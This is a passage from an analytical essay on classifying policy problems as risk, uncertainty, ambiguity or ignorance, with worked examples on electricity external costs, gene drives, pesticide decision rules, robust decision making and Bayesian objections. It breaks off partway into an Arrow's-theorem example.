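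Stirling concluded in 2010 that the overlapping ranges "can support almost any ranking order of technologies". This is arithmetically correct, because every technology's lowest estimate is 0.03 cents or less and every highest estimate is at least 0.88 cents, so picking values freely within each range could produce any order. But giving wind a higher figure than coal would mean combining a high estimate for wind with a very low one for coal, probably from studies of different countries and decades.

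A fairer test is to compare technologies within the same study. Sundqvist and Soderholm's detailed list has ten entries that cover both coal and wind, four of them from ExternE. In nine of the ten, the highest figure for wind is below the lowest for coal. The two ranges overlap in the oldest, an American study from 1982. Sundqvist and Soderholm tentatively concluded that coal and oil do the most harm and that solar, wind and hydropower tend to do the least. They add that this pattern held in a statistical analysis that allowed for method, income and how much of the fuel cycle each study covered.

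Nuclear power and gas do swap ranks between studies. Ottinger and colleagues (1991) put nuclear at 3.81 cents and gas at 1.00 to 1.62, while Rowe and colleagues (1995) put nuclear at 0.01 cents and gas at 0.22. Both American studies built up their estimates from the damage done by individual plants. So Stirling's claim fails for at least one important pair of technologies, though it holds for some others.

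### How much could better practice narrow the spread?

Part of the spread reflects real differences between plants, not disagreement. A dirty coal plant upwind of a city does more harm than a clean one on a remote coast, and a good study should find a difference. In the late 1990s ExternE used a common approach in 15 countries, ten of which reported figures for coal. The low estimates ran from 0.84 cents in Sweden to 9.61 in France, a roughly elevenfold range produced by differences between places, plants and national teams. Stating which plant a figure describes would remove much of the confusion.

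Some estimates were also poor. Several early studies valued pollution by the cost of controlling it, assuming that regulators had already balanced that cost against the damage. One American team used the price of fitting scrubbers to remove sulphur dioxide, about $1,500 to $2,000 a ton. Power companies found cheaper ways to cut emissions, such as burning low-sulphur coal, and permits to emit a ton sold for $100 to $200 for most of 1992 to 1997. In this case, better information would have lowered the estimate about tenfold.

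Decisions about what to include are harder to classify. A British study that counted only health and global warming put hydropower at 0.09 cents. A Norwegian study that also counted recreation, fish, nature conservation and reindeer herding put it at 2.68 to 26.26 cents. The rivers and methods also differed, so scope can't explain the whole gap. Analysts could agree on a standard checklist, but someone would still have to decide which effects to put on it.

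A similar decision about scope affected the ranking of nuclear power in a 1988 German study by Hohmeyer, which put nuclear at 7.17 to 14.89 cents and fossil fuels at 2.37 to 6.53. More than 80% of the low nuclear figure came from charges for using up uranium and for public research spending. Without them it would be below 1.5 cents, less than the low figure for fossil fuels, although the fossil fuel figure may include similar charges. Sundqvist and Soderholm doubt that resource depletion is an external cost in the economist's sense. They may well be right, but a government could still care about leaving uranium for later generations.

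The purest value choices concern death and the future. Medical research can estimate how much sooner people die because of air pollution, but it can't determine whether to count the deaths or the time lost. Between its 1995 and 1999 reports, ExternE switched from valuing each of these deaths as a whole statistical life to valuing the years of life lost, so a death six months early counted as half a year. The change cut the value assigned to these deaths by up to a factor of 100.

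For global warming, the 1999 reports gave average costs from 0.55 to 12.48 cents per kWh. That range partly reflects scientific uncertainty about the damage and partly the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which analysts reduce the value of future losses. At 3%, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $5 today, and at 1%, about $37. Lowering the rate from 3% to 1% raised ExternE's middle estimate from 1.73 to 4.32 cents. ExternE had concluded in 1995 that valuing climate damage required so many normative judgements that "the potential for synthesis or consensus is remote".

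These causes overlap, so multiplying their factors together can't show how much of coal's 17,000-fold range each cause explains. The sizes of the factors suggest that value choices matter at least as much as differences between sites, and that a large part of the range would remain even with better practice.

Later results agree more closely, which defenders of the method can cite in its favour. Wind Energy – The Facts, a wind-industry handbook, reports that research groups have converged on the external costs of electricity, except for nuclear power and the long-term effects of climate change. Those exceptions involve rare disasters and people not yet born, where the probabilities and the values are hardest to settle. ATSE's *The hidden costs of electricity*, an Australian report, cites ExternE figures of €41 per megawatt-hour for black coal, €4 for nuclear power and €0.9 for onshore wind.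 These rank the three clearly, though the report acknowledges large uncertainties and gaps. But ExternE's approach had become dominant, and many later analysts borrowed its numbers as well as its methods. Groups that use the same value of life will tend to agree whether or not the public shares it.

Stirling's complaint about false precision therefore holds up better than his claim about rankings. Many of the 63 studies gave tiny uncertainty ranges or none, so a minister who read only one of them would not have known how much its answer depended on its assumptions. Later experience can't be used to check these estimates, as it can for road deaths, because external costs have no market price to compare them with. A minister choosing between coal and wind could have relied on almost any study that covered both, but one choosing between nuclear power and gas would have needed to know what each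 study counted and how it valued a death.

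## Deciding which states a problem is in

An analyst should start by breaking the problem into questions that can be answered separately. A minister comparing nuclear power with gas, for example, faces one question about how often cooling pumps fail and another about how much weight to give to people not yet born. The analyst then asks three things about each question.

1. Can people list the possible outcomes? A simple check is to show the list to someone with different experience, such as a farm worker or a nurse. If every new reader adds an outcome, the list is not complete.
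2. Do the parties agree on what counts as harm, and on how much each harm matters? It helps to ask about an outcome as if it had already happened. If the riverside town had flooded last year and everyone accepted the same survey of the damage, would they still disagree about how bad it was?
3. Do the probabilities have a basis that rivals would accept? The analyst can ask someone who wants the opposite decision whether they would use the same figure. Anyone who rejects it should have to offer another figure and a reason, since people sometimes reject sound numbers in bad faith.

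A problem falls under risk if the list of possible outcomes is complete, people agree on what counts as harm, and there are accepted probabilities. An incomplete list points to ignorance, a dispute about harm points to ambiguity, and a lack of accepted probabilities points to uncertainty. A problem can easily be in two or three of these states at once.

The analyst should also record outward signs of each state. When competent studies disagree widely, recalculating their results with the same value judgements can help show why. If that closes most of the gap, the problem was mainly ambiguity. If the gap remains, and differences between sites don't explain it, the problem is more likely uncertainty. A dispute that continues after the parties have agreed on the facts is another sign of ambiguity. Past surprises in similar systems suggest ignorance, so the history of CFCs is a reason for caution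 about any other long-lived synthetic gas. Close agreement between studies is weaker evidence of risk than it looks, because researchers may all have missed the same effect, as they did with ozone loss before anyone had thought of it.

Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up Scientific Incertitude*, a set of slides for a symposium in Tokyo, listed his own signs for each state and the methods he would use there:

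| State | Signs | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Engineered components; closed, predictable systems; frequent incidents; familiar settings | Combined probabilities; optimisation; decision trees; predictive models; Delphi surveys, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds |
| Uncertainty | Open, changing systems; rare events; human factors; changing settings | Ranges in place of single values; sensitivity tests; safety margins; rules of thumb for decisions; rules on who must supply evidence and who must persuade |
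| Ambiguity | Disputes over pros and cons; contrasting effects; diverse perspectives; alternative options | Scenarios; backcasting, which works backwards from a desired future; interactive models; mapping and Q-methods, which chart people's viewpoints; public deliberation; democratic procedures |
| Ignorance | New agents or ways for them to spread; surprising conditions; new alternatives; "wilful blinkers" | Open-ended research and monitoring; presumptions about evidence; flexible, reversible and diverse options; resilience and adaptability |

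These signs can suggest which state a problem is in, but they don't prove it. Pilots make mistakes, for example, but airlines have good records of accidents, so human factors don't necessarily rule out estimating a probability. The methods also overlap. A sensitivity test, which changes one assumption at a time, works as well on the value of a life as on the failure rate of a pump. In the last row, Stirling mixes ways of learning more, such as monitoring, with qualities that make an option safer to choose when people can't learn enough.

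### Gene drives in several states at once

Gene drives, the genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population, show why it helps to split a problem up. Stirling and colleagues explain that releasing just a few modified organisms might alter or suppress a whole population of pests or disease carriers. One possible target is a malaria mosquito that lives across sub-Saharan Africa. Suppose that a developer proposes to suppress it. The three questions might give these answers:

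| Question about the gene drive | Complete list of outcomes? | Agreement on harm? | Accepted probabilities? | Main state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often do mosquitoes in laboratory cages inherit the gene? | Yes | Not at issue | Yes, after enough matings | Risk |
| How far would the gene spread in the wild? | Yes | Not at issue | No | Uncertainty |
| Would the loss of the mosquito be an ecological harm? | Yes, for the loss itself | No | Not needed | Ambiguity |
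| Is a gene drive better than other ways of fighting malaria? | Partly | No | For some of the alternatives | Ambiguity and uncertainty |
| What else might change once the mosquito has gone? | No | Only for the known effects | No | Ignorance |

Assessors have to ask experts how far the gene would spread in the wild. Formal methods of questioning can at least stop two experts from using "negligible" for different probabilities. Stirling and colleagues point out that assessors could question residents and other affected people the same way, but they knew of no one who had.

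To judge the loss of the mosquito, a risk assessor needs a loss function, a rule that converts a predicted change into an amount of harm. The rule is easy to write in finance, where the change is already in money, but in ecology it depends on values. A malaria doctor and a conservationist may both accept a prediction that the mosquito population will fall by 90%, yet the doctor may count no loss and the conservationist a large one.

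The comparison with other ways of fighting malaria may matter most to the people who live with the result. Stirling and colleagues argue that exposing people to a risk is unethical if a more benign alternative exists, so an assessment of the gene drive alone can't justify a release. They also say that developers who fail to involve the public at this early stage are likely to meet immediate opposition. Their example is the company Oxitec, which proposed to release genetically engineered sterile male mosquitoes in the Florida Keys. (Oxitec's insects did not carry a gene drive.)

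Stirling and colleagues also say that a new technology always involves some ignorance. This is true, but if it applies to every new product, regulators can't use it to decide which ones need special care. Gene drives stand out because a genetic change could spread by itself through an entire species. An unexpected effect might therefore cover a continent before anyone noticed it, and might be hard to reverse.

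Splitting the problem into five questions is useful to both sides of the argument. A developer who reports only the cage results has answered only one of them, and an opponent who describes the whole project as a leap into the unknown is ignoring those results.

### Screening

A regulator with thousands of products to consider can't hold a citizens' panel on each. Klinke, Dreyer and colleagues (2006), in *Precautionary Risk Regulation in European Governance*, whose team included Stirling, proposed that officials should first screen each threat, then appraise it in a way that suits its features, and only then decide how to manage it. An earlier paper from the same project, Renn, Stirling and Müller-Herold (2004), in *The precautionary principle*, explains the screening step in detail. Officials ask four questions in order:

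1. Is the threat definitely serious? A chemical might cause cancer, for example, or persist and build up in living things. If so, officials presume that they should prevent it, unless there is some overriding need for it.
2. Is it scientifically uncertain? Weak theory, an unprecedented product or inadequate data is enough. The threat then goes to precautionary appraisal, which considers benefits and alternatives as well as harms and requires the proponents to make the case.
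3. Is it complex or large in scale? If so, it goes to an extended risk assessment by independent specialists.
4. Is it politically ambiguous? If so, it goes to a discussion that includes interest groups and affected citizens.

The agency's own staff carry out a standard risk assessment of any threat that passes all four, starting from a presumption in favour of approval. This is meant to keep effort in proportion. Renn and colleagues admit that involving more people takes longer, often leads to inconsistent compromises and can make a decision harder for outsiders to follow.

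A gene drive would probably go to precautionary appraisal because it is unprecedented. If officials stopped there, they would not ask whether it was also politically ambiguous. Renn and colleagues address this by letting officials assign different aspects of a threat to different types of appraisal at the same time, and change the assignment later if new problems appear.

Unlike Stirling's matrix, the scheme covers how serious a threat is and treats ignorance as part of scientific uncertainty. Including seriousness is an improvement for a busy regulator, but merging ignorance with uncertainty may encourage officials to put ranges on the known outcomes and forget to look for others.

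The test for ambiguity is the weakest part. Its criteria include political mobilisation, conflict between institutions and news coverage, as well as fairness in who bears the harm. Most of these measure how visible a dispute is. A harm to people with no lobby could therefore be classed as routine, and a well-funded campaign could get a trivial matter sent to a citizens' panel. A better test would be to ask a varied group of affected people how they would judge the outcome if it had already happened.

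The rule for scientific uncertainty is also blunt, because Renn and colleagues rule out risk assessment for any threat that meets even one of the criteria. Stirling was less strict in his 2016 paper on precaution, where the wider methods can supplement risk assessment instead of replacing it. His approach makes more sense for gene drives, because a sound measurement of inheritance in cages is worth keeping.

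Renn and colleagues tested part of the screening on 79 organic chemicals. They assumed that 35 of these, all common industrial chemicals, posed no large-scale environmental threat. The other 44 were named in the Montreal, Kyoto and Stockholm agreements on ozone, climate and persistent pollutants. One filter combined how long a chemical lasts with how far it travels. A chemical failed this filter if, for instance, its half-life was over 50 days and it typically travelled more than 340 km before breaking down. The other filter combined persistence with a tendency to collect in fat. All 44 listed substances failed at least one filter, and none of the industrial chemicals did, though five needed a closer look.

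This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers tested the limits on the same chemicals they had used to set them. A fair test would use different chemicals. The trial also covered only seriousness, which for chemicals is the easiest of the four questions to quantify. It does support the idea that filters can be useful even when nobody knows how a chemical does harm. A filter for persistence and range could have flagged CFCs before anyone understood their effect on ozone, but somebody would have had to choose those two properties without hindsight.

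### Objections to the grid

Ambiguity is in the matrix's row for sound probabilities, which looks odd because it is hard to see how anyone could have a sound probability for something they can't define. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) holds, in the principles behind its guidance on uncertainty, that assessors cannot quantify the uncertainty of a question they can't define well.

Whether an ill-defined outcome can have a probability depends on why it is ill-defined. Suppose ecologists agree that a new crop has a 60% chance of reducing skylark numbers by less than 5%, a 30% chance of reducing them by 5% to 20%, and a 10% chance of reducing them by more. The probability of harm is then 40% if harm means a fall of 5% or more, and 10% if it means a fall of more than 20%. Both probabilities are sound, and the parties disagree only about which definition to use. The ambiguity cell makes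 sense in cases like this, where each party has a clear definition. But if someone asks for the probability of "damage to nature" and can't say what would count, EFSA is right that there is no number to give, and the first remedy is to rewrite the question so that it defines the damage.

A more serious problem is that the outcomes axis covers both missing outcomes and disputed ones. Suppose nobody in the county has noticed the harmful dust from its new road surface. The crash probabilities are sound and everyone agrees on the value of a life, but the list of outcomes omits the dust. Stirling would surely call this ignorance, but on a literal reading of the headings it belongs under ambiguity, even though nobody disagrees.

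Schnarr and Mertz (2022), in *States of Uncertainty, Risk–Benefit Assessment and Early Clinical Research*, deal with this by adding a third dimension, asking separately what could happen, how likely it is and how to evaluate it. In their scheme, ambiguity means that people know the outcome and its likelihood but not how to judge it. In their example, a deaf child may learn to interpret the signals from a cochlear implant, yet the deaf community regards the whole intervention as a disruption of its culture. The road dust case, by contrast, involves a gap in knowledge of outcomes. Schnarr and Mertz add that ambiguity can accompany their other states, which fits the gene drive.

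Their own examples show that the third dimension is sometimes hard to apply. They classify a therapy using modified stem cells as ambiguous because it is unclear whether the modification improves or worsens the cells' effect on patients. But a long enough trial could measure that, so the problem seems to be a gap in knowledge of the outcome. They also compare ambiguity to learning a board game, where a beginner can't tell whether a move is good. A beginner can gain the missing experience by playing, whereas the two sides of the argument over implants may already have plenty of experience and still disagree.

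Kutej and Rass treat ambiguity as a form of incomplete knowledge, but Stirling's point that it applies even to past events is a good reply. Two people can know everything about last year's implant operation and still disagree about whether it did the child good. But his reply does not justify the single axis, because if people can dispute the value of an outcome they fully know, evaluation should be a separate question.

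The best defence of the single axis is that facts and values are hard to separate when someone draws up the list. A hydropower study may leave out reindeer herding because the researchers haven't heard of the herders or because they don't think herding matters, and a reader often can't tell which. The three questions are safer to use than the two-by-two grid, though the grid is easier to remember.

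### Who classifies, and what they gain

Two honest analysts can classify the same question differently. In his blog post on the language of uncertainty, Stirling argues that people can know only the uncertainty "under a particular view", not the actual uncertainty in a situation. Schnarr and Mertz give an example from gene therapy for two rare inherited diseases, where the inserted DNA might trigger leukaemia. Because trials had found no such case, Schnarr and Mertz classed the danger as a risk with an estimated probability. They conceded that, with only five to ten patients in each trial, someone else could reasonably place it in a less definite state.

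The choice matters a great deal to a patient. If ten patients have had no leukaemia, the true rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, because a 26% rate would produce no cases in ten patients about 5% of the time. Combining several trials would lower that limit. "No cases so far" and "up to about one in four, on this trial alone" describe the same evidence, but a company looking for volunteers would probably prefer the first description.

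Stirling thinks such preferences explain much of the pressure to call everything a risk. His 2012 slides list protection from liability, the limits of insurance and the remits of institutions among the causes. As a result, the people promoting a technology can leave others to bear its unexpected harms, which Stirling calls "organised irresponsibility", a phrase he borrows from the sociologist Ulrich Beck. For example, a company whose product passed an official risk assessment can later argue that nobody could have foreseen the damage.

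But people can also gain from exaggerating what they don't know. Stirling names tobacco and asbestos among the products whose regulation suffered from self-serving interpretations of uncertainty, and he accepts that governments may invoke precaution to protect their industries from foreign competition. A company might call a hazard well understood while seeking approval for a product, then call the same hazard uncertain if regulators propose a ban.

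Renn and colleagues would open the screening step to outside parties, because officials have to choose what to protect and which effects to measure before they can classify anything. Stirling worries that a tidy procedure could still reinforce the habits of the institution that runs it. A simple safeguard is to record who classified each question, on what evidence, and who disagreed. The parties need to settle a disagreement only if it affects what they would do next. For example, if one expert classifies the spread of a gene drive as risk and another as uncertainty, both may still want a trial on a remote island first, and the disagreement would matter only if one of them wanted to skip the trial and release it on the mainland.

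## Appraising options when the probabilities are unknown

Suppose a regulator has to decide about a new pesticide. Its experts agree that the pesticide might do almost no harm to wildlife, moderate harm or severe harm, but they have no firm basis for saying how likely each outcome is. Stirling calls this condition uncertainty. The regulator can approve the pesticide, approve it with limits, such as a ban on spraying near rivers, or refuse it.

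Analysts often start by describing a few possible futures, called scenarios, and estimating how each option would turn out in each one, without saying how likely the futures are. The invented figures below show the net benefit in £ million compared with refusal.

| Option | Benign | Moderate harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 100 | 20 | −200 |
| Approve with limits | 60 | 35 | −40 |
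| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each option here is best in one scenario, so the regulator can't simply choose one that is best in all of them and needs another way to decide.

### Decision rules

An optimist would approve the pesticide because approval might bring 100, the best possible result. Decision theorists call this rule maximax. A pessimist would use the maximin rule, which picks the option with the least bad worst result. The worst results are −200 for approval, −40 for limits and 0 for refusal, so the pessimist would refuse the pesticide.

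The American statistician Leonard Savage set out a third rule, minimax regret, in 1951. Regret is the difference between an option's payoff in a scenario and the payoff of the best option for that scenario. If the regulator refuses the pesticide and it turns out to be benign, the regret is 100.

| Option | Regret if benign | Regret if moderate | Regret if severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
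| Approve | 0 | 15 | 200 | 200 |
| Approve with limits | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Refuse | 100 | 35 | 0 | 100 |

Under this rule, the regulator chooses approval with limits, the option with the smallest figure in the last column. Practitioners also call the rule "least worst regret", and according to *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (2016), they use it often.

The three rules all sound reasonable, but each leads to a different decision and each has flaws. Maximax ignores the possible loss of £200 million. Under maximin, the regulator would refuse the pesticide even if allowing it with limits would gain £1 billion in the benign scenario and lose only £1 in the severe one. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the climate and the economy, finds that maximin is often too conservative and that minimax regret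 is less so.

A stranger flaw of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the answer. Suppose the regulator could also subsidise the pesticide, which would bring 300 in the benign scenario, 0 in the moderate one and −500 in the severe one. The regulator would reject the subsidy, because its largest regret is 500. But the best benign result is now 300, so the largest regret for limits rises from 40 to 240, while the largest regret for approval stays at 200. Under this rule, the regulator should now approve the pesticide without limits, even though the payoffs of both options are unchanged.

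The regulator could instead treat the three scenarios as equally likely. The average is then −27 for approval, 18 for limits and 0 for refusal, so limits are best. This result depends on how the analysts divided the future into scenarios. If they split severe harm into separate scenarios for fish, bees and birds, with the same figures in each, the average for limits falls to −5 and refusal is best.

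### How likely would severe harm have to be?

It is often more useful to turn the question round. The regulator doesn't know the probability of severe harm, but can calculate how high it would have to be to change the decision. To keep the algebra short, leave out the moderate scenario and let p be the probability of severe harm. The expected net benefits are:

Approve: 100(1 − p) − 200p = 100 − 300p

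Approve with limits: 60(1 − p) − 40p = 60 − 100p

Refuse: 0

Approval and limits are equal when p is 20%, and the figure for limits falls to zero when p is 60%. Approval is therefore best if severe harm is less than 20% likely, limits are best between 20% and 60%, and refusal is best above 60%. Two experts who put the probability at 30% and 50% don't need to agree, because limits are best on either figure. Putting the moderate scenario back, with a 30% chance, lowers the thresholds to about 12% and 53%.

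The regulator should also vary the figures in the table to see how the thresholds change. If severe harm under full approval would cost 400 instead of 200, for example, the lower threshold drops from 20% to 10%. The 2025 review of climate models describes this kind of sensitivity analysis as the most common way to deal with unknown probabilities, although it does not produce a single answer.

The figure for limits matters more. The farm workers who used 2,4,5-T could not follow the official instructions, and the same might happen here. If farmers often sprayed near rivers despite the limits, severe harm might cost 150 instead of 40. Limits would then not be the best choice at any probability, and the regulator should approve the pesticide if severe harm is less than 33% likely and refuse it otherwise. So a study of how farmers behave might be more useful than another study of the chemical.

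Changing one figure at a time can mislead, though. If severe harm causes a loss of 400 under approval and also a loss of 150 under limits, limits are again the best option for probabilities between about 14% and 29%.

### Ranges of probability

Experts who can't give one probability can often give a range. *Review of risk and uncertainty concepts for climate change assessments* (Ha-Duong, 2012) uses the example of a bag of 100 marbles, of which between 30 and 50 are black. The probability of drawing a black marble is between 0.3 and 0.5, and there is no evidence for preferring one figure in that range to another.

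If the evidence on severe harm supports the same range, the expected benefit is between 10 and 30 for limits and between −50 and 10 for approval, so limits are the best option throughout the range. A range of 10% to 30% is less helpful because it includes the 20% threshold. The regulator can rule out refusal, but needs more evidence or another reason to choose between approval and limits.

Analysts can also combine ranges. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018), written for the European Food Safety Authority, gives a simple example. Experts judge there is less than a 10% chance that a food contains more than 10 mg of a substance per kilogram, and less than a 5% chance that people eat more than 0.2 kg of the food a day. Intake of the substance can exceed 2 mg a day only if at least one of these amounts is exceeded, so the chance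 is below 10% + 5%, or 15%, whether or not the two amounts are related. If the experts knew the amounts were independent, they could lower this limit only slightly, to 14.5%.

A decision-maker may need only an upper limit on a probability. Smith and Stern (2011), in *Uncertainty in science and its role in climate policy*, suggest that policy-makers could ask climate scientists whether the probability of an outcome is below, say, half a percent, instead of asking for the probability itself. The pesticide regulator could ask each expert whether severe harm is less than 20% likely.

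### Robust decision making

Real problems may involve thousands of scenarios. Analysts can use robust decision making, a method developed at the American think tank RAND, to find options that perform acceptably across many models of the future, rather than the option that is best in the most likely one. They first agree with the people involved on the options and on what counts as an acceptable result. They then run each option through many simulated futures, identify the conditions in which it fails, and compare the options' costs with how often they succeed. Finally, they improve the options, add new futures and repeat the process.

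The US Bureau of Reclamation began exploring such methods in 2012, in a study of the Colorado River, which supplies water to nearly 40 million people. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) describes the river as a case of "deep uncertainty". Planners use the term for conflicting priorities as well as unknown likelihoods, so it includes some of what Stirling calls ambiguity.

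The analysts combined different river flows, demands for water and operating rules into 23,508 futures. One of their tests was whether Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, would stay above 1,000 feet. Under existing management, the test was likely to fail if the river's average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and there was also an eight-year drought with an average below 13 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.)

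They then tested packages of measures such as water conservation, reuse and desalination. In futures where the flow declined, the two packages that best protected the lake cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A package that put more emphasis on the environment cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion but protected the lake less well.

The seven states that share the river could compare these packages without agreeing on a climate forecast. But a follow-up study brought probabilities back in. It found that if a severe decline in flow was about 30% likely, the packages would probably not be enough, and the states would need bigger changes, such as new ways of pricing water. That figure is a threshold, like those for the pesticide. The futures also covered a narrower range than their number suggests, because the analysts used a single model of the river system and only six scenarios for demand.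 Running more combinations of known factors would not reveal a factor that nobody has thought of.

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, applied minimax regret to climate policy. They assembled 100 models from published components for economic growth, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming. They calculated the best emissions path for each model, then tested every path in all 100. The path with the smallest maximum regret reached zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. The path they calculated by giving every model equal probability reached zero nearly thirty years later.

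The regret-based path is strict because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused, on average, four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little, and 15 times as much in the worst cases. The largest regrets came from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth. On the strict path, peak warming averaged 2.2°C and ranged from 1.8°C to 2.6°C across the models, while some other paths allowed as much as 5°C.

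Rennels and colleagues attribute the faster cuts to the switch from averages to regret, but this can't fully explain them, because the path with the lowest *average* regret also reached zero in 2050. For any fixed list of options, the one with the lowest average regret also has the highest average benefit, because regret is calculated by comparing every option with the same best result in each scenario. In the pesticide table, for example, limits come first on both measures. Part of the thirty-year gap therefore probably arose because the researchers optimised the equal-probability path freely but chose the regret-based paths from the 100 they already had. The models also left out climate tipping points, and the policies could not change as people learned more.

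### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians think much of this effort to avoid probabilities is misguided, because a coherent person always has them. Frank Ramsey in Britain and Bruno de Finetti in Italy developed this view independently in the 1920s and 1930s. *De Finetti on Uncertainty*, a paper on de Finetti's economics, explains how he proposed to measure a belief. A person's probability for an event is the highest price they would pay for a ticket that pays out if the event happens, divided by the payout. An expert who would pay up to 30p for a ticket worth £1 if the pesticide does severe harm has a probability of 30%. The expert doesn't need records of similar cases, so the method works for events that happen only once. Supporters cite insurers at Lloyd's of London, who were reportedly ready to cover the capture of the Loch Ness Monster.

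A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss, and the Dutch book argument is meant to show why a person's stated beliefs should be consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of a person who is 51% confident that a statement is true and also 51% confident that it is false. This person would pay 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true, and another 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so they lose 2 cents whatever happens. If they were 49% confident of each, they would sell the two tickets for a total of 98 cents and then have to pay out $1.

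De Finetti called beliefs coherent if nobody could use them to guarantee such a loss, and he proved that coherent beliefs must obey the rules of probability. In 1954 Savage, who had earlier set out minimax regret, extended the theory from bets to choices in general. He showed that people whose preferences satisfy certain axioms act as if they assigned probabilities to events and chose the option with the highest expected value to them.

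The objection is hard to dismiss when a decision is unavoidable. In the version of the pesticide problem without moderate harm, a regulator who approves the product acts as if severe harm were less than 20% likely, and one who refuses it acts as if severe harm were more than 60% likely. A Bayesian would say the regulator should state the probability so that others can challenge it. Rules that ignore probability can also lead to absurd decisions. A regulator following maximin would refuse the pesticide even if every expert put the chance of severe harm at one in a million.

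The European Food Safety Authority's more practical guidance asks assessors to quantify the combined effect of as many of the uncertainties they identify as possible. It prefers numbers partly because words such as "likely" are vague, and words such as "negligible" can imply a judgement about what matters, which is a decision-maker's job. Some object that there is too little data, but Benford and colleagues reply that experts can judge the probability of any well-defined conclusion if they have at least some relevant evidence. If a figure seems too precise, the experts should give a wider range.

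The guidance gives experts a scale of nine probability ranges, from "almost impossible" (0–1%) to "almost certain" (99–100%). Unsure experts can start with the whole scale and cross out the ranges they don't find credible. If they can't cross out any, they report that the assessment is inconclusive. Assessors describe in words whatever they can't quantify, but they must not call it "minor" or "unlikely", because anyone who knows that much could have included it in the number. Users of Stirling's matrix could usefully adopt this rule too.

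### What coherence leaves out

Coherence requires a person's beliefs to fit together, but it does not supply evidence for them. Suppose one expert thinks severe harm is 5% likely and another thinks it is 65% likely. Both are coherent if they put the chance of no severe harm at 95% and 35% respectively, yet the first would approve the pesticide and the second would refuse it. The Dutch book argument gives the regulator no reason to prefer one estimate to the other.

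Smith and Stern make the same point about Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in light of new evidence. People can use it to handle probabilities correctly, but not to judge whether a given probability is good enough to act on. Smith and Stern call probabilities that are reliable enough for this "decision-relevant", and distinguish them from "flimsy" ones. An expert may know that a personal estimate is flimsy and rationally refuse to bet on it. Experiments suggest that insurance professionals also see a difference, since premiums are higher when the probability of a loss is unclear.

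A Bayesian could point out that the regulator, unlike the expert, can't refuse to bet, but the regulator can still avoid a sure loss without having a single probability. The Dutch book argument assumes that a person would buy or sell a ticket at the same price. Ha-Duong describes someone who buys a ticket for a €100 prize at €30 and sells it at €50, which shows only that they put the chance of winning between 0.3 and 0.5. Someone with that range for severe harm would pay at most 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the harm occurs, and at most 50 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. The two tickets together guarantee a dollar, and they would never spend more than 80 cents on the pair. However, a range sometimes leaves the decision open, as 10% to 30% does for the pesticide.

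A single number can also hide disagreement. The average of 5% and 65% is 35%, which would lead to approval with limits, an option that neither expert would choose. Limits may be a sensible compromise, but a minister who hears only "35%" won't know that they are a compromise, or that finding out which expert is closer to the truth could change the decision. The European guidance partly prevents this, because assessors have to record the experts' reasoning and judgements, though not who said what.

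De Finetti was less strict about this than his reputation suggests. *De Finetti on Uncertainty* cites his little-known Italian writings to argue that he accepted a distinction between risk and uncertainty when people reasonably disagree about a probability. Feduzi, Runde and Zappia also find a case for uncertainty in his work on insurance.

These writings support Stirling better than the remark he quotes from de Finetti, that probabilities "do not exist". De Finetti was attacking only the belief in objective probabilities. He likened it to belief in fairies and witches in a preface reproduced in Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)*. He rejected objective probabilities for dice as much as for new pesticides, so his remark can't be used to distinguish risk from uncertainty.

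EFSA and Stirling are closer in practice than their philosophies suggest. EFSA calls uncertainty "personal and temporal" and says that no single true uncertainty exists, which Stirling would accept. It also allows ranges and inconclusive answers. For the pesticide, a reasonable procedure would be to ask each expert separately for a range, publish all the ranges so that any disagreement is visible, and compare them with the thresholds of 20% and 60%.

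Better probabilities won't help if people disagree about the figures in the table. Suppose a farmer and an angler both think severe harm is 30% likely. The farmer accepts the table's figures and prefers limits, which have an expected benefit of 30. The angler cares more about the river and thinks the losses from severe harm are four times as bad as the table shows. With those losses, limits have an expected benefit of 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 160, or −6, so the angler thinks the regulator should refuse the pesticide.

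## Arrow's theorem and the case against a single verdict

The farmer and the angler agree on the chance of severe harm, but the farmer wants limits on the pesticide and the angler wants a refusal. Stirling argues that the regulator cannot rely on any formula to turn everyone's values fairly into one ranking of the options, and he cites a theorem that the American economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951.

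Stirling has made both a strong and a weak claim on this basis. In 2001 he wrote that single definitive answers in risk assessment are "fundamentally meaningless", even in principle. In 2010 he wrote only that, under ambiguity, there is "no guarantee, as a matter of logic" that scientific analysis will lead to one policy answer. Only the weak claim allows for cases in which one option is clearly best.

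Stirling did not simply become more cautious over time. The next sentence of the 2010 article calls definitive science-based decisions "a fundamental contradiction in terms". Stirling (2012) was most careful in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, where he wrote that no general form of analysis can guarantee uniquely optimal answers across specific cases. In 2016, however, he described a single combined preference function as a "deeply irrational aim".

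### Three advisers and a circle

Suppose a minister asks a grid engineer, a climate scientist and a campaigner to rank gas, nuclear and wind power. All three advisers accept the same forecasts, but the engineer cares most about reliable supply, the scientist about carbon emissions, and the campaigner about accidents and radioactive waste.

| Adviser | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid engineer | Gas | Nuclear | Wind |
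| Climate scientist | Nuclear | Wind | Gas |
| Campaigner | Wind | Gas | Nuclear |

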